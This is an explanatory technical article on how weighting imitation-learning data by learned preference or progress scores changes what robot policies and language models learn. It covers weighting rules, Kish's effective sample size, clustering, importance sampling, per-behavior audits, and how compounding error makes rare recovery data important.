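# What Weighting Training Data by Learned Preference Scores Does to the Range of Behaviors a Model Learns

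## How does a preference score become a weight on training data?

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded behavior. A robot arm can learn to fold shirts from recordings of people steering it, and a language model learns to write from text that people have written. In the basic version, every recording counts equally. With data weighting, a second model, the scorer, gives each recording a preference score, which is a number for how good it is, and recordings with high scores count more in training. The factor by which an example's influence goes up or down is its weight. The crudest form of the method simply discards the worst data.

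A model trained by imitation learns behaviors in roughly the proportions in which they appear in its data. Weighting good examples more heavily therefore also makes some behaviors rarer in its training, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Imitation in robots and in text

In robotics the standard form of imitation is behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning: the model receives what the demonstrator observed and has to predict what the demonstrator did. The trained model, which turns observations into actions, is a policy. Training minimizes an average error over the N recorded examples:

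L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(o_i), a_i)

Here o_i is an observation, a_i is the action the demonstrator took, and π_θ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ. The error ℓ is usually the squared difference for continuous actions, such as joint movements, and cross-entropy (minus the log of the probability the model assigned to the correct option) for discrete choices.

A language model in pretraining does the same thing with text. The observation is the passage so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word:

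L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_h log π_θ(token h of text i | the tokens before it)

Foster and colleagues treat this as behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss, so the mathematics of weighting carries over from one field to the other. They also point out that the setup doesn't assume the recorded behavior is optimal. The learner is trained to imitate the demonstrator, including any mistakes.

That is the case for weighting. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and larger datasets often include clumsy recordings by less experienced operators, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, observe of robot data. Suppose the operators fumble a sleeve in one recording out of five. A policy that fits the average loss perfectly will fumble one time in five as well, and more recordings from the same operators won't cure it. *SARM2* (2026) lists the same complaints about cloning, that it needs costly demonstrations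 and keeps policies close to them. In the shirt-folding experiments of Chen, Yu and colleagues, plain behavior cloning succeeded in 8% of attempts from a flattened shirt, and cloning with weights from a learned scorer succeeded in 83%. It would be hard to argue from that result for treating all data alike. (There is a way to use quality scores without weights, called conditioning, which keeps all the data and gives the model each example's quality as an input.)

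### Where the scores come from

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, so they showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best one. They then trained a reward model on those choices. A reward model is a scorer that learns from human preferences or from labels of task progress or success.

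With only two options, their training formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every item has a score s, and the probability that a judge prefers item B to item A depends only on the difference:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

If A scores 1 and B scores 2.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives B an 82% chance of winning. The formula also converts choices into score differences, so if judges pick B nine times out of ten, the difference is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Training adjusts a neural network until its scores reproduce the recorded choices as closely as possible. The network can then score a single item without a comparison.

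Adding ten to every score leaves all of these probabilities unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, which matters when converting it into a weight.

For pretraining text, the judge is often a language model. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on four criteria, including educational value. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer on the answers and ran it over a corpus of 260 billion tokens. They chose comparisons for much the same reason as Ziegler and colleagues: on ten texts that the researchers had ranked by writing style, the judge's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, against 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) updated the method with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and narrower educational criteria. Their best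 scorer agreed with the judge on 91.7% of held-out comparisons, but that figure doesn't show how well the judge's choices match a teacher's.

Many scorers used to weight training data are not preference models in the strict sense. An older kind of text classifier picks out documents that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Robotics usually uses a task-progress model instead. Chen, Yu and colleagues had annotators mark where each subtask of folding a shirt begins and ends, converted the marks into a number between 0 and 1 for the share of the task completed, and trained a network to predict that number from video. Labels based on elapsed time would have been less work to produce but poor, because the same fully flattened shirt could then have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

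Failed attempts are hard to label for progress, because progress in them can go up and down. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) therefore combines progress labels from expert recordings with comparisons that include failed ones, where the model only has to predict which of two recordings did the task better. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison et al., 2026) uses a pretrained video-language model without training a scorer. It gives the model a clip and the statement that the clip completes the task, then takes the log-probability of the answer "True" as the score.

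### Four ways to turn a score into a weight

Once every example has a weight w_i, the average loss becomes a weighted average:

L_w(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i

When all the weights are equal, the weighted loss reduces to the unweighted loss. Instead of weighting the loss, a developer can sample training examples with probability proportional to w_i, which has the same effect on average. Either way, the developer needs a rule for converting a score s into a weight.

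**Threshold.** The weight is 1 if s is at least some cutoff c, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the weights is then just the number of examples kept, and the weighted loss is the plain average over those examples. This is hard filtering, so filtering is a special case of weighting and everything below applies to it. Garrod and colleagues filtered this way, keeping only documents above the median on accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. That left 51.94 million of 322.25 million documents, or 16.12%. (Three unrelated scores would have left 12.5%, so the criteria overlap somewhat.)

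**Exponential weighting** gives each example a weight of exp(s/β), where s is its score and β is a temperature. As β approaches zero, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring examples, and as β grows, the weights become equal. Wettig and colleagues sampled documents by this rule. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, applied it to actions in simulated control tasks and had to cap the weights because a few grew large enough to ruin training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues also cap the weights, but they multiply the score by β instead of dividing by it, so in their paper a large β concentrates the weight on the highest scores.

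A **clipped linear ramp** gives a score s a weight of 0 below a lower point a, 1 above an upper point b, and (s − a)/(b − a) in between. Chen, Yu and colleagues base their weights on such a ramp, with a and b set two standard deviations below and above the average gain in progress.

In **proportional weighting**, the weight is the score itself, which only makes sense if scores are never negative. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a version that gives examples with negative reward a weight of zero. It also describes ordinary fine-tuning as the case where every reward equals one.

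A made-up dataset shows how much the weights can differ between these rules. It has 1,000 shirt-folding clips: 700 clean folds, 200 slow but sound ones, and 100 in which the operator drops a sleeve, lets go and grasps again. Suppose the scorer gives each clip in these groups a score of 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table gives each group's share of the total weight under each rule.

| Rule | Clean folds (score 3) | Slow folds (score 2) | Regrasps (score 1) |
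|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Threshold at 1.5 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Ramp from 0.5 to 2.5 | 80.0% | 17.1% | 2.9% |
| Proportional to score | 80.8% | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 88.9% | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 96.0% | 3.7% | 0.25% |

Adding ten to every score leaves every Bradley-Terry comparison unchanged. The exponential shares also stay the same, because the extra factor appears in every weight and cancels. The proportional shares become nearly equal, with the regrasps rising back to 8.7%, and a fixed threshold of 1.5 keeps everything. Exponential weighting and percentile cutoffs are therefore safer for scores without a natural zero. Halving the temperature β cut the regrasps to about a seventh of their former share. The temperature affects this dataset more than the choice between a ramp and a proportional rule does.

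### What the weighted model ends up fitting

Write p(x) for the frequency of example x in the original data, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. Training with weights and the logarithmic loss minimizes

−Σ p(x) w(x) log q(x)

Let Z = Σ p(x) w(x) be the average weight, and let q*(x) = p(x) w(x) / Z be the reweighted distribution. Dividing the loss by Z gives −Σ q*(x) log q(x), the cross-entropy between q* and the model's distribution q. This equals the entropy of q*, which training can't change, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q* to q, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when q equals q*. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, weighted training reproduces the data distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one. The shares in the table are the q* of each rule. Under hard filtering, q* is the original distribution restricted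 to the examples that passed.

A policy models what to do in a situation, not how often the situation comes up, so the ideal policy depends only on the relative weights of actions recorded in the same situation. If every action recorded after a dropped sleeve has the same low weight, the ideal policy for that moment doesn't change. But the moment contributes less to the loss, so when data or model capacity is limited, the policy may not learn what to do there.

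Exponential weighting has a further justification. Suppose a developer wants a model with a high average score that also stays close to the original data, and writes this as

maximize (average of s under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Collecting terms turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*), with q*(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z. The first term is constant, so the best q is q*. Ziegler and colleagues give this formula for the optimum when p is a pretrained language model and they optimize with reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues derive the same form by capping the divergence, with β as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Wettig and colleagues conclude that sampling documents by exp(s/β) and training normally approximates training on everything and then using reinforcement learning to steer the model toward high-scoring documents. The result is approximate partly because they sample without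 replacement, so no document can count more than once, however high its score.

β sets how much score the developer demands for each unit of departure from the data, so a small β makes sense only for someone who trusts the scorer a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the model within the range where the reward model was still valid. The optimality result applies only to the score, however, and does not guarantee anything about behaviors that the score leaves out.

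### Coverage, and why it differs from variety

Behavioral coverage is how far the weighted data still contain the situations and responses that the model will need in use. This differs from variety. The last of the ten texts that Wettig and colleagues ranked by style was a random string of letters and digits. Such a string is unlike anything else in a corpus, so dropping it reduces variety, but it doesn't reduce coverage. The hundred regrasps may all look much alike, but a robot that has just dropped a sleeve needs them. Such moments come up because, as Foster and colleagues describe, a small early deviation can carry a policy into situations where it imitates less accurately. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate, but a dataset can be large by that measure and still lack a response that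 a situation requires.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define coverage precisely for language models in *The Coverage Principle*. A model fails to cover a response at level N if the response is at least N times as probable under the data distribution as under the model. The coverage profile is the fraction of responses drawn from the data distribution that the model fails to cover at level N. Here N corresponds to the number of answers the model produces before a checker keeps the best one. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for that procedure to work. A model with a low average loss can still have a bad profile, because the loss averages over all responses while coverage depends on the rare ones. They also note that a model is unlikely to cover a task that the training data do not cover.

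If the model fits q* perfectly, their ratio for example x is p(x)/q*(x), which equals Z/w(x), the average weight divided by the example's own. For the regrasps, it is about 6 at β = 1 and about 40 at β = 0.5. A ratio of 40 could be acceptable for a chatbot that can make a hundred attempts at a problem, but even a ratio of 6 could hurt the performance of a robot handling a shirt, which gets one attempt at a time. Under the threshold rule, the regrasps have weight zero, so the ratio is infinite and a model that fits q* perfectly would never produce them, however many attempts it made.

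## How much data is left after weighting?

A country has two regions, one with 80% of the people and one with 20%, and a statistics office interviews 1,000 people in each. A plain average of the 2,000 answers would give the small region too much influence, so the office gives each answer from the large region four times the weight of an answer from the small one. Kalton, Brick and Lê calculate the resulting loss of precision in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys. The weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of 1,471 answers from people picked at random across the whole country. That number is the effective sample size. The ratio of the actual size to the effective size, here 2,000/1,471 = 1.36, is what the survey statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect in 1965.

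The arithmetic doesn't depend on why the weights are unequal, so it works just as well for demonstrations that a scorer has weighted.

### Kish's formula

Suppose each of n examples supplies one measurement y_i, such as its training loss. The measurements are independent and all have the same variance v. With the weights as fixed numbers, the weighted average Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i has variance

v · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)²

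A plain average of n_eff measurements has variance v / n_eff. Setting the two equal gives Kish's formula:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the result unchanged. A second form uses the coefficient of variation of the weights, CV, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. If the average weight is w̄, then Σ w_i = n·w̄ and Σ w_i² = n·w̄²·(1 + CV²), so

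n_eff = n / (1 + CV²)

If all the weights are equal, the CV is zero and the effective sample size is the full n. In the two-region survey, the weights 4 and 1 have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the CV is 0.6 and the design effect is 1.36, as above.

Because the formula squares the weights, a few very large ones cause most of the loss in effective data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning control from recorded data, gives the example of a single step with a weight of e^10 among steps with weights like e^2. By Kish's formula, one such step and 1,000 of the smaller ones act like 1.8 equally weighted steps. As one would expect, the paper also found severe overfitting when a policy was trained with steep exponential weights on the smallest dataset for a simulated maze task, which had 0.1 million steps.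 The policy did much better on its training data than on held-out data from the same source. The paper advises against weighted cloning altogether, since a method that follows the scorer's gradient did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. That gap is partly due to other causes, such as the fact that weighted cloning can only blend actions already in the data, while the gradient method can go somewhat beyond them.

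### Exponential weights and cutoffs

For exponential weighting, where w = exp(s/β), the loss has a simple formula if the scores s follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such scores the average of exp(k·s) is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2). Taking k = 1/β gives the average weight, and k = 2/β gives the average squared weight:

average of w = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

average of w² = exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²)

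The retained fraction n_eff/n is the square of the mean weight divided by the mean squared weight, which equals exp(−σ²/β²). The mean score cancels, so the fraction depends only on the ratio σ/β.

Under hard filtering, the effective sample size is the number of examples kept. If k examples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, both sums in Kish's formula equal k, so the effective size is k²/k = k.

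The table shows the results of applying both methods to 10,000 demonstrations. The last two columns show how many standard deviations each method adds to the average score when the cutoff is set to keep the same effective number of demonstrations.

| σ/β | 10,000 demonstrations act like | Rise in average score, exponential weights | Rise in average score, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,800 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
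| 1 | 3,700 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 180 | 2.00 | 2.45 |

At σ/β = 1, a demonstration one standard deviation above average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and the effective amount of data falls by almost two thirds. At σ/β = 2, the factor is 7.4, and half of the total weight falls on the top 228 demonstrations. The effective amount of data declines steeply because the ratio is squared in the exponent. A developer who copies a value of β from another project, where the scores had a different spread, could end up with any of the ratios in the table.

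Gentle exponential weights raise the score more than a cutoff does for the same loss of data. At σ/β = 1 the two are about even. With steeper weights the cutoff does better, because exponential weighting then puts too much weight on a few extreme scores.

A good overall figure can hide a bad one. In the made-up set of 1,000 shirt-folding clips, exponential weighting with β = 0.5 leaves an effective size of 755, which looks healthy, although the regrasps have only 0.25% of the weight. (The effective size within one behavior needs its own calculation.)

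Sampling examples in proportion to their weights has practical advantages over weighting the loss. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that normalizing weights within a minibatch, the small group of examples used in one training step, gives an estimate that is biased and noisier than one from examples drawn directly from the reweighted distribution. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, adds that a sampler saves computation because it almost never loads a frame with a very low weight. But a sampler doesn't add any demonstrations, so at σ/β = 2 its batches are largely repeats of the same few hundred recordings.

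### Frames from one trajectory resemble each other

Those figures count demonstrations, but a robot policy trains on individual frames. At 200 frames each, 10,000 demonstrations contain two million frames. These are not two million independent measurements, because the frames of one trajectory show the same shirt, operator and lighting. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several households in one village.

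Let m be the number of frames in a trajectory, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two frames of the same trajectory are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than frames from different trajectories, and 1 if they are identical in whatever is being measured. The sum of m measurements then has variance m·v from the individual frames plus m(m − 1)·ρ·v from the pairs. Independent frames would give m·v alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect for clustering:

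1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, this is 10.95, so the two million frames are equivalent to about 183,000 independent ones, or 18 per trajectory. Recording more frames per trajectory would hardly help, because at this correlation a trajectory can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 20 independent frames.

The value 0.05 is an illustration taken from household surveys. Frames a fraction of a second apart could easily be more alike than neighbors are. Kalton and colleagues put ρ near zero for age and sex and at 0.03 to 0.05 for many other variables, but note that it can be high for something like access to a clinic, which a whole village either has or lacks. Shirt color is similar in the robot data. All 200 frames show the same color, so ρ is 1, and the two million frames contain at most 10,000 independent observations of it. The gripper's position changes from frame to frame and would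 have a lower ρ, so the same dataset has a larger effective size for questions about gripper position than for questions about shirt color.

Kish combined the effects of weighting and clustering by multiplying them. In a worked example from Kalton and colleagues, a survey of 5,000 households has a design effect of 1.22 from unequal weights and 1.80 from clustering. The product is 2.20, so the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of 2,277 households.

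Kish proposed the product on intuition. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derived it from a model in which all measurements have the same variance and any two in the same cluster have correlation ρ. For clusters of equal size, they showed that the true design effect is at most the product. In their algebra, the two are equal if all members of a cluster share one weight, as they do when a scorer rates whole trajectories. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) gives each trajectory a single weight that grows exponentially with how far its total reward exceeds the reward expected from its starting position, since raw rewards would favor trajectories with lucky starts.

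For the 10,000 demonstrations, σ/β = 1 gives a combined design effect of 2.72 × 10.95, or about 30, which reduces the effective sample size from two million frames to about 67,000. At σ/β = 2, the effective sample size is about 3,300.

### How far weights can move a dataset

Importance sampling is a way to learn about one distribution from a sample of another. A statistician has examples from p but wants averages under q*, and so multiplies each example by the ratio of its probability under q* to its probability under p. Weighted training does the same, with the ratio w/Z, where Z is the average weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked how many examples this takes. Under fairly general conditions, the answer is about

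exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q*, the average of log(w/Z) over the reweighted distribution

The estimate is probably close with many more examples than this and probably wrong with many fewer, because a sample that small is unlikely to contain the kinds of examples that make up most of q*.

For a cutoff that keeps a fraction f of the data, exp(D) is 1/f, the same as Kish's design effect. For exponential weights on normally distributed scores, D is σ²/(2β²). Even at σ/β = 2, the required number is about 7, which is no obstacle for someone with 10,000 demonstrations.

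Long sequences require far more data, because the divergences of independent choices add up. Suppose a trajectory consists of 100 independent choices between a careful movement and a hasty one. The operators chose the careful one half the time, and weights on whole trajectories are meant to raise that to 70%. (Chatterjee and Diaconis treat the same case as a binomial distribution.) Each choice adds 0.082 to D, for a total of 8.2, so the developer needs about exp(8.2), or roughly 3,700, trajectories. For 200 choices, that number is squared, to about 14 million. If the scorer can judge each choice separately, the developer can weight the choices instead of the trajectories, and Kish's design effect is then only 1.16 per choice, however long the trajectory. This is a good reason to score short segments.

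Kish's design effect for whole 100-choice trajectories is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, a far more pessimistic figure than 3,700. The variance depends heavily on very rare trajectories with enormous weights. Most samples contain none of these trajectories but can still give close estimates. For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis say that sample sizes based on variance are often unnecessarily large.

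Variance estimated from the sample itself tends to err the other way, because it looks small if the enormous weights haven't turned up yet. In the 100-choice case, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, which made the estimate look as if it had converged when it hadn't. Something similar applies to the 180 in the table above, which is an average over all possible scores, including rare ones around four standard deviations above the mean. A set of 10,000 usually has no score that high, so applying the formula to an actual set would usually give more than 180.

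Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a more reliable check, which is the largest single weight's share of the total weight, with 1% as a possible limit. The step with weight e^10 among 1,000 steps with weight e^2 has a share of 75%. They also show that this check can fail. Suppose one recording in a million should carry half of the total weight. A sample of 1,000 recordings will almost certainly miss it, and the weights in the sample will all look the same, so no calculation on them can reveal a good behavior that nobody recorded.

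The formula exp(D) is also only a rule of thumb on a logarithmic scale. In the 100-choice case, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 3.9, or a factor of nearly 50, so 3,700 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. For estimates of small probabilities, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges if and only if the probability ratio of an example drawn from the target distribution becomes negligible compared with the sample size. D is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, which doesn't by itself determine whether the condition holds.

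### When Kish's formula misleads

Kish derived his formula by assuming that the weights are unrelated to the measurements. Kalton and colleagues give an extreme case where this assumption fails. A survey office adjusts its weights so that the numbers of men and women match the census, then uses the survey to estimate the proportion of women. The estimate has no sampling error, because the weights fix it at the right value. Kish's formula still gives a loss of precision, because the weights are unequal.

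Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, studied less extreme cases. When some people don't answer a survey, statisticians commonly divide the sample into cells, by age for instance, and give more weight to respondents in cells where few people answered. The usual view was that this reduces bias but increases variance. In simulations with ten cells, Little and Vartivarian varied how well the cells predicted who would respond and how well they predicted the answers. The typical errors (root mean squared errors) below are for samples of 400 with a response rate of 52%, where the true average was about 26.4.

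| Cells predict response | Cells predict answers | Error without weights | Error with weights | Error by Kish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | Strongly | 7.02 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Weakly | Strongly | 1.15 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Strongly | Not at all | 1.07 | 1.66 | 1.61 |

Kish's rule is about right in the last row, where the weights are unrelated to the answers and only add noise. In the middle row, there was little bias to remove, but weighting still made the estimate more precise. This is because some cells have too many respondents by chance and others too few, and the weights return each cell to its share of the full sample.

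This benefit doesn't carry over to preference weights, which don't match the data to any known shares. But an estimate made with them can still be more precise than Kish's formula implies if the scorer favors the less variable group. Suppose 5,000 demonstrations come from experts, whose grip positions have a variance of 1, and 5,000 come from novices, whose grip positions have the same average but a variance of 4. The average over all 10,000 has a variance of 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025. The average over the experts alone has a variance of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. By Kish's formula, dropping the novices halves the data, yet the estimate becomes more precise. If the scorer favored the more variable group instead, the formula would understate the loss.

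Kish's formula is best treated as a warning about possible problems with preference weights. It describes the precision of an average, and a large neural network may not respond to weights in the same way.

### Restoring a population, or leaving it

In the expert and novice example, both groups gripped the shirt in the same place on average. Usually the averages would differ, and weighting would then change what the model learns as well as how precisely it learns it. Survey statistics and preference weighting have opposite aims here.

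Survey weights correct for an imbalance in who ended up in the data. The classic method, inverse-probability weighting, was described by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and weights each unit by one over its probability of selection, π_i. A household with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 households. The weighted total is right on average because a household with value y_i enters the sample with probability π_i and contributes y_i/π_i when it does, so its expected contribution is y_i. Little and Vartivarian describe nonresponse weights as an extension of this method, in which the probability of selection is multiplied by the probability of answering. In the procedure that Haziza and Beaumont describe for national statistical offices, the office further adjusts the weights so that the weighted data match known population totals, and sometimes then trims the most extreme weights.

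Survey weights help describe a population that exists independently of the survey. Kolenikov, West and Lugtig (2020), in *A Checklist for Assessing the Analysis Documentation for Public-Use Complex Sample Survey*, describe weights as the foundation for conclusions about a finite population. Without them, the two-region survey would give the wrong national average.

Preference weights don't adjust the data to match such a population. The unweighted recordings already represent what the operators did, fumbles included, and the developer moves away from them on purpose. The loss of effective sample size is therefore a tradeoff and not in itself an error. Kolenikov and colleagues reason about surveys in the same way. If interviewing people in clusters cuts travel costs by a factor of five and efficiency by a factor of two, clustering is the better choice. Going from 10,000 demonstrations to an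 effective 3,700 can likewise be worthwhile if the policy folds better afterwards, as the weighted policy did in the experiments of Chen, Yu and colleagues.

A statistics office can often compare its weighted survey with a census and see, for example, that the survey has too few rural households. The developer has no such reference for checking whether the weighted demonstrations include enough regrasps, so someone has to decide how many the robot will need.

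*Learning to Fold* uses both kinds of weight. It samples frames with exponential weights so that the policy learns mostly from good actions. The same network also predicts things like the garment type and whether the fold will succeed, and the skewed sample would give the wrong frequencies for these predictions. The training procedure therefore weights their losses by the inverse of each frame's sampling probability, which restores the original data distribution for the predictions while the policy still learns mostly from good actions.

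## Which behaviors lose their weight first?

Weighting shrinks some behaviors much more than others, and a short formula gives the amount. Suppose a developer sorts the training frames by behavior, such as folding, waiting or recovering from a slip. If behavior b makes up a share p_b of the frames, and its frames have an average weight of w̄_b, then

new share of b = p_b · w̄_b / w̄

where w̄ is the average weight of all frames. A behavior loses share whenever its average weight is below the overall average. A rare behavior and a common one with the same average weight shrink by the same factor, but the rare one has less to spare.

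A dataset might show recovery behavior, meaning what a demonstrator does to get back on course after a slip, in 2% of its frames. If those frames have an average weight of 0.1 and the rest average 0.8, the overall average is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.786. Recovery then gets 0.002/0.786, or about 0.25%, of the total weight.

A starting share of 2% may even be too high. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to teach robots to recover, found that only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, contain any recovery. If recovery takes up a fifth of each such episode, it makes up about 0.7% of the frames in the dataset.

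The 2,000 recovery frames might average a weight of 0.1 because each has that weight, or because 200 have a weight of 1 and the other 1,800 have a weight of 0. If the 98,000 non-recovery frames all have a weight of 0.8, recovery's share is 0.25% in both cases, but Kish's formula gives different effective sizes.

| Weights of the 2,000 recovery frames | Effective recovery frames | Effective frames overall |
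|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | 2,000 | 98,500 |
| 200 at 1, and 1,800 at 0 | 200 | 98,200 |
| All 0 | 0 | 98,000 |

The overall effective size barely changes even if every recovery in the dataset gets zero weight, so the developer has to compute the effective size within each behavior. Multiplying the recovery weights by eight would bring recovery back to 2% of the total weight, but in the second row it would only give the same 200 frames more weight.

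Those 200 frames may also include few or no complete recoveries. If a recovery lasts two seconds at 30 frames a second, 2,000 frames hold about 33 recoveries. The surviving 200 could be the last six frames of each one, or three complete recoveries and part of a fourth.

### An audit by behavior

A developer can check for such losses before training a policy:

1. List the behaviors that the policy will need in use, before looking at any scores. "Recovery" is probably too coarse an entry, since letting go of a badly gripped sleeve and smoothing out a wrinkle are different skills.
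2. Label the frames. A random sample of trajectories will do for common behaviors, but rare ones need a targeted search, and the developer then has to correct for that search when estimating their original shares. *EgoRecovery* (2026), which trains robots with videos of people recovering from staged failures, uses a label on each frame to mark the recovery phase. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, marked only the moment when a correction starts, because annotators can disagree about where the whole episode begins and ends.
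3. Record the weights that training actually uses, after any clipping and thresholds.
4. For each behavior, compute the old share, the average weight, the new share and the effective size, using only that behavior's frames. Also count how many separate trajectories still have some weight.
5. Watch the recordings that lost the most weight, and decide whether the policy can do without them.

The last step needs human judgment because no formula gives the number of regrasps needed. The audit covers only the data, so testing whether the trained policy can recover requires starting it from a bad position, as the benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026) does.

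### Why a needed behavior can score low

A scorer can give a recovery a low score without being wrong. Hu and colleagues divide a human operator's actions after taking over from a struggling robot into recovery and correction. A recovery segment ends in a state that normal demonstrations visit earlier in the task, and a corrective segment ends in one that they visit later. By this definition, recovery moves backward, so an accurate measure of progress must fall.

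Hu and colleagues want policies to learn to go back to a good starting position anyway. Many positions of a shirt and hanger are good enough to start from, but very few count as a shirt on a hanger, so going back takes less precision than finishing the step. A policy can learn to do this from fairly little data and then try the step again. If a grasp works 60% of the time and the policy can always return to a good starting position, at least one of three independent attempts works 94% of the time.

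Careful behavior has a similar problem because it looks slow. In the shirt-folding experiments of Chen, Yu and colleagues, a segment was guaranteed full weight only if its pace would finish the whole task in about a minute and a half. They put that threshold at the fastest 5% of demonstrations. An operator who stops to check that the shirt is flat makes no progress during the pause, although the fold may depend on that check.

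Filtering whole recordings by duration is even cruder, since each regrasp makes a recording longer. In *ARM*, a study of towel folding, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept slow episodes because they contain important recoveries. They also multiplied each segment's progress by the length of its episode relative to the average, so that a slow operator's steps weren't undervalued. But the multiplier also applies to losses, so a retreat in an episode of twice the average length counts as twice the loss. Their weighting gives segments with large losses a weight of zero.

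Rare situations can also be unfamiliar to the scorer. Chen, Yu and colleagues left trajectories with serious mistakes out of the scorer's training data, and they describe misgrasps and recovery attempts as outside the distribution it learned from. At the start of one successful run, the scorer's progress estimate stayed near zero while the robot struggled with misgrasps. The estimate is sensible, but it does little to distinguish a useful regrasp from a useless one.

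A filter that keeps only successes also leaves hard tasks underrepresented, because they produce fewer successes. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) trained small language models to act as agents by imitating a stronger model. Training only on filtered data raised the accuracy of individual actions by 25 percentage points, but it didn't improve task completion in any of four combinations of model and benchmark. Adding successful trajectories for tasks the stronger model had first failed did help. One small model went from completing 13% of customer-service tasks to 53%. But the added trajectories made up 64% of that training set, so some of the gain could come from having almost three times as much data.

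### Why rarity misleads once the policy is in control

Recovery can matter more than 2% of the time, even if it is only 2% of the data, because a robot policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes what the robot sees next. A small error can take the robot to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it makes a larger error, and so on. Researchers call this compounding error. For a model that labels photographs, 2% would be a reasonable estimate, since its answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next.

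Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad it can get. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, it can make as many as

T² · ε

mistakes on average, instead of the T · ε that one might expect. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from the steps that remain afterwards, all of which can go wrong because the policy has never seen anything like them.

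For example, suppose folding a shirt takes 300 decisions and the policy errs once in 1,000 decisions while it is on course. It will make at least one error in 26% of its attempts. If every decision after the first error is also wrong, it will average 41 wrong decisions per attempt. If it can get back on course within ten decisions, the average is about 3. Recovery, with 0.25% of the training weight, would then determine the outcome of a quarter of all attempts. The 2% in the original data reflected the operators' error rate, which can differ from the policy's.

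Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm to deal with this. It begins with behavior cloning on expert demonstrations. The developer then runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds these answers to the dataset and retrains on the full dataset. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the policy tends to reach.

Ross and colleagues prove that a policy's extra cost is then at most about u · T · ε, where ε is the error rate in the states the policy reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows with T instead of T². If nobody can recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the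 worst case, questioning the expert gives no improvement over behavior cloning. Recovery data are therefore useful for mistakes that can be corrected, such as dropping a sleeve, but do little for those that can't, such as dropping a glass that breaks.

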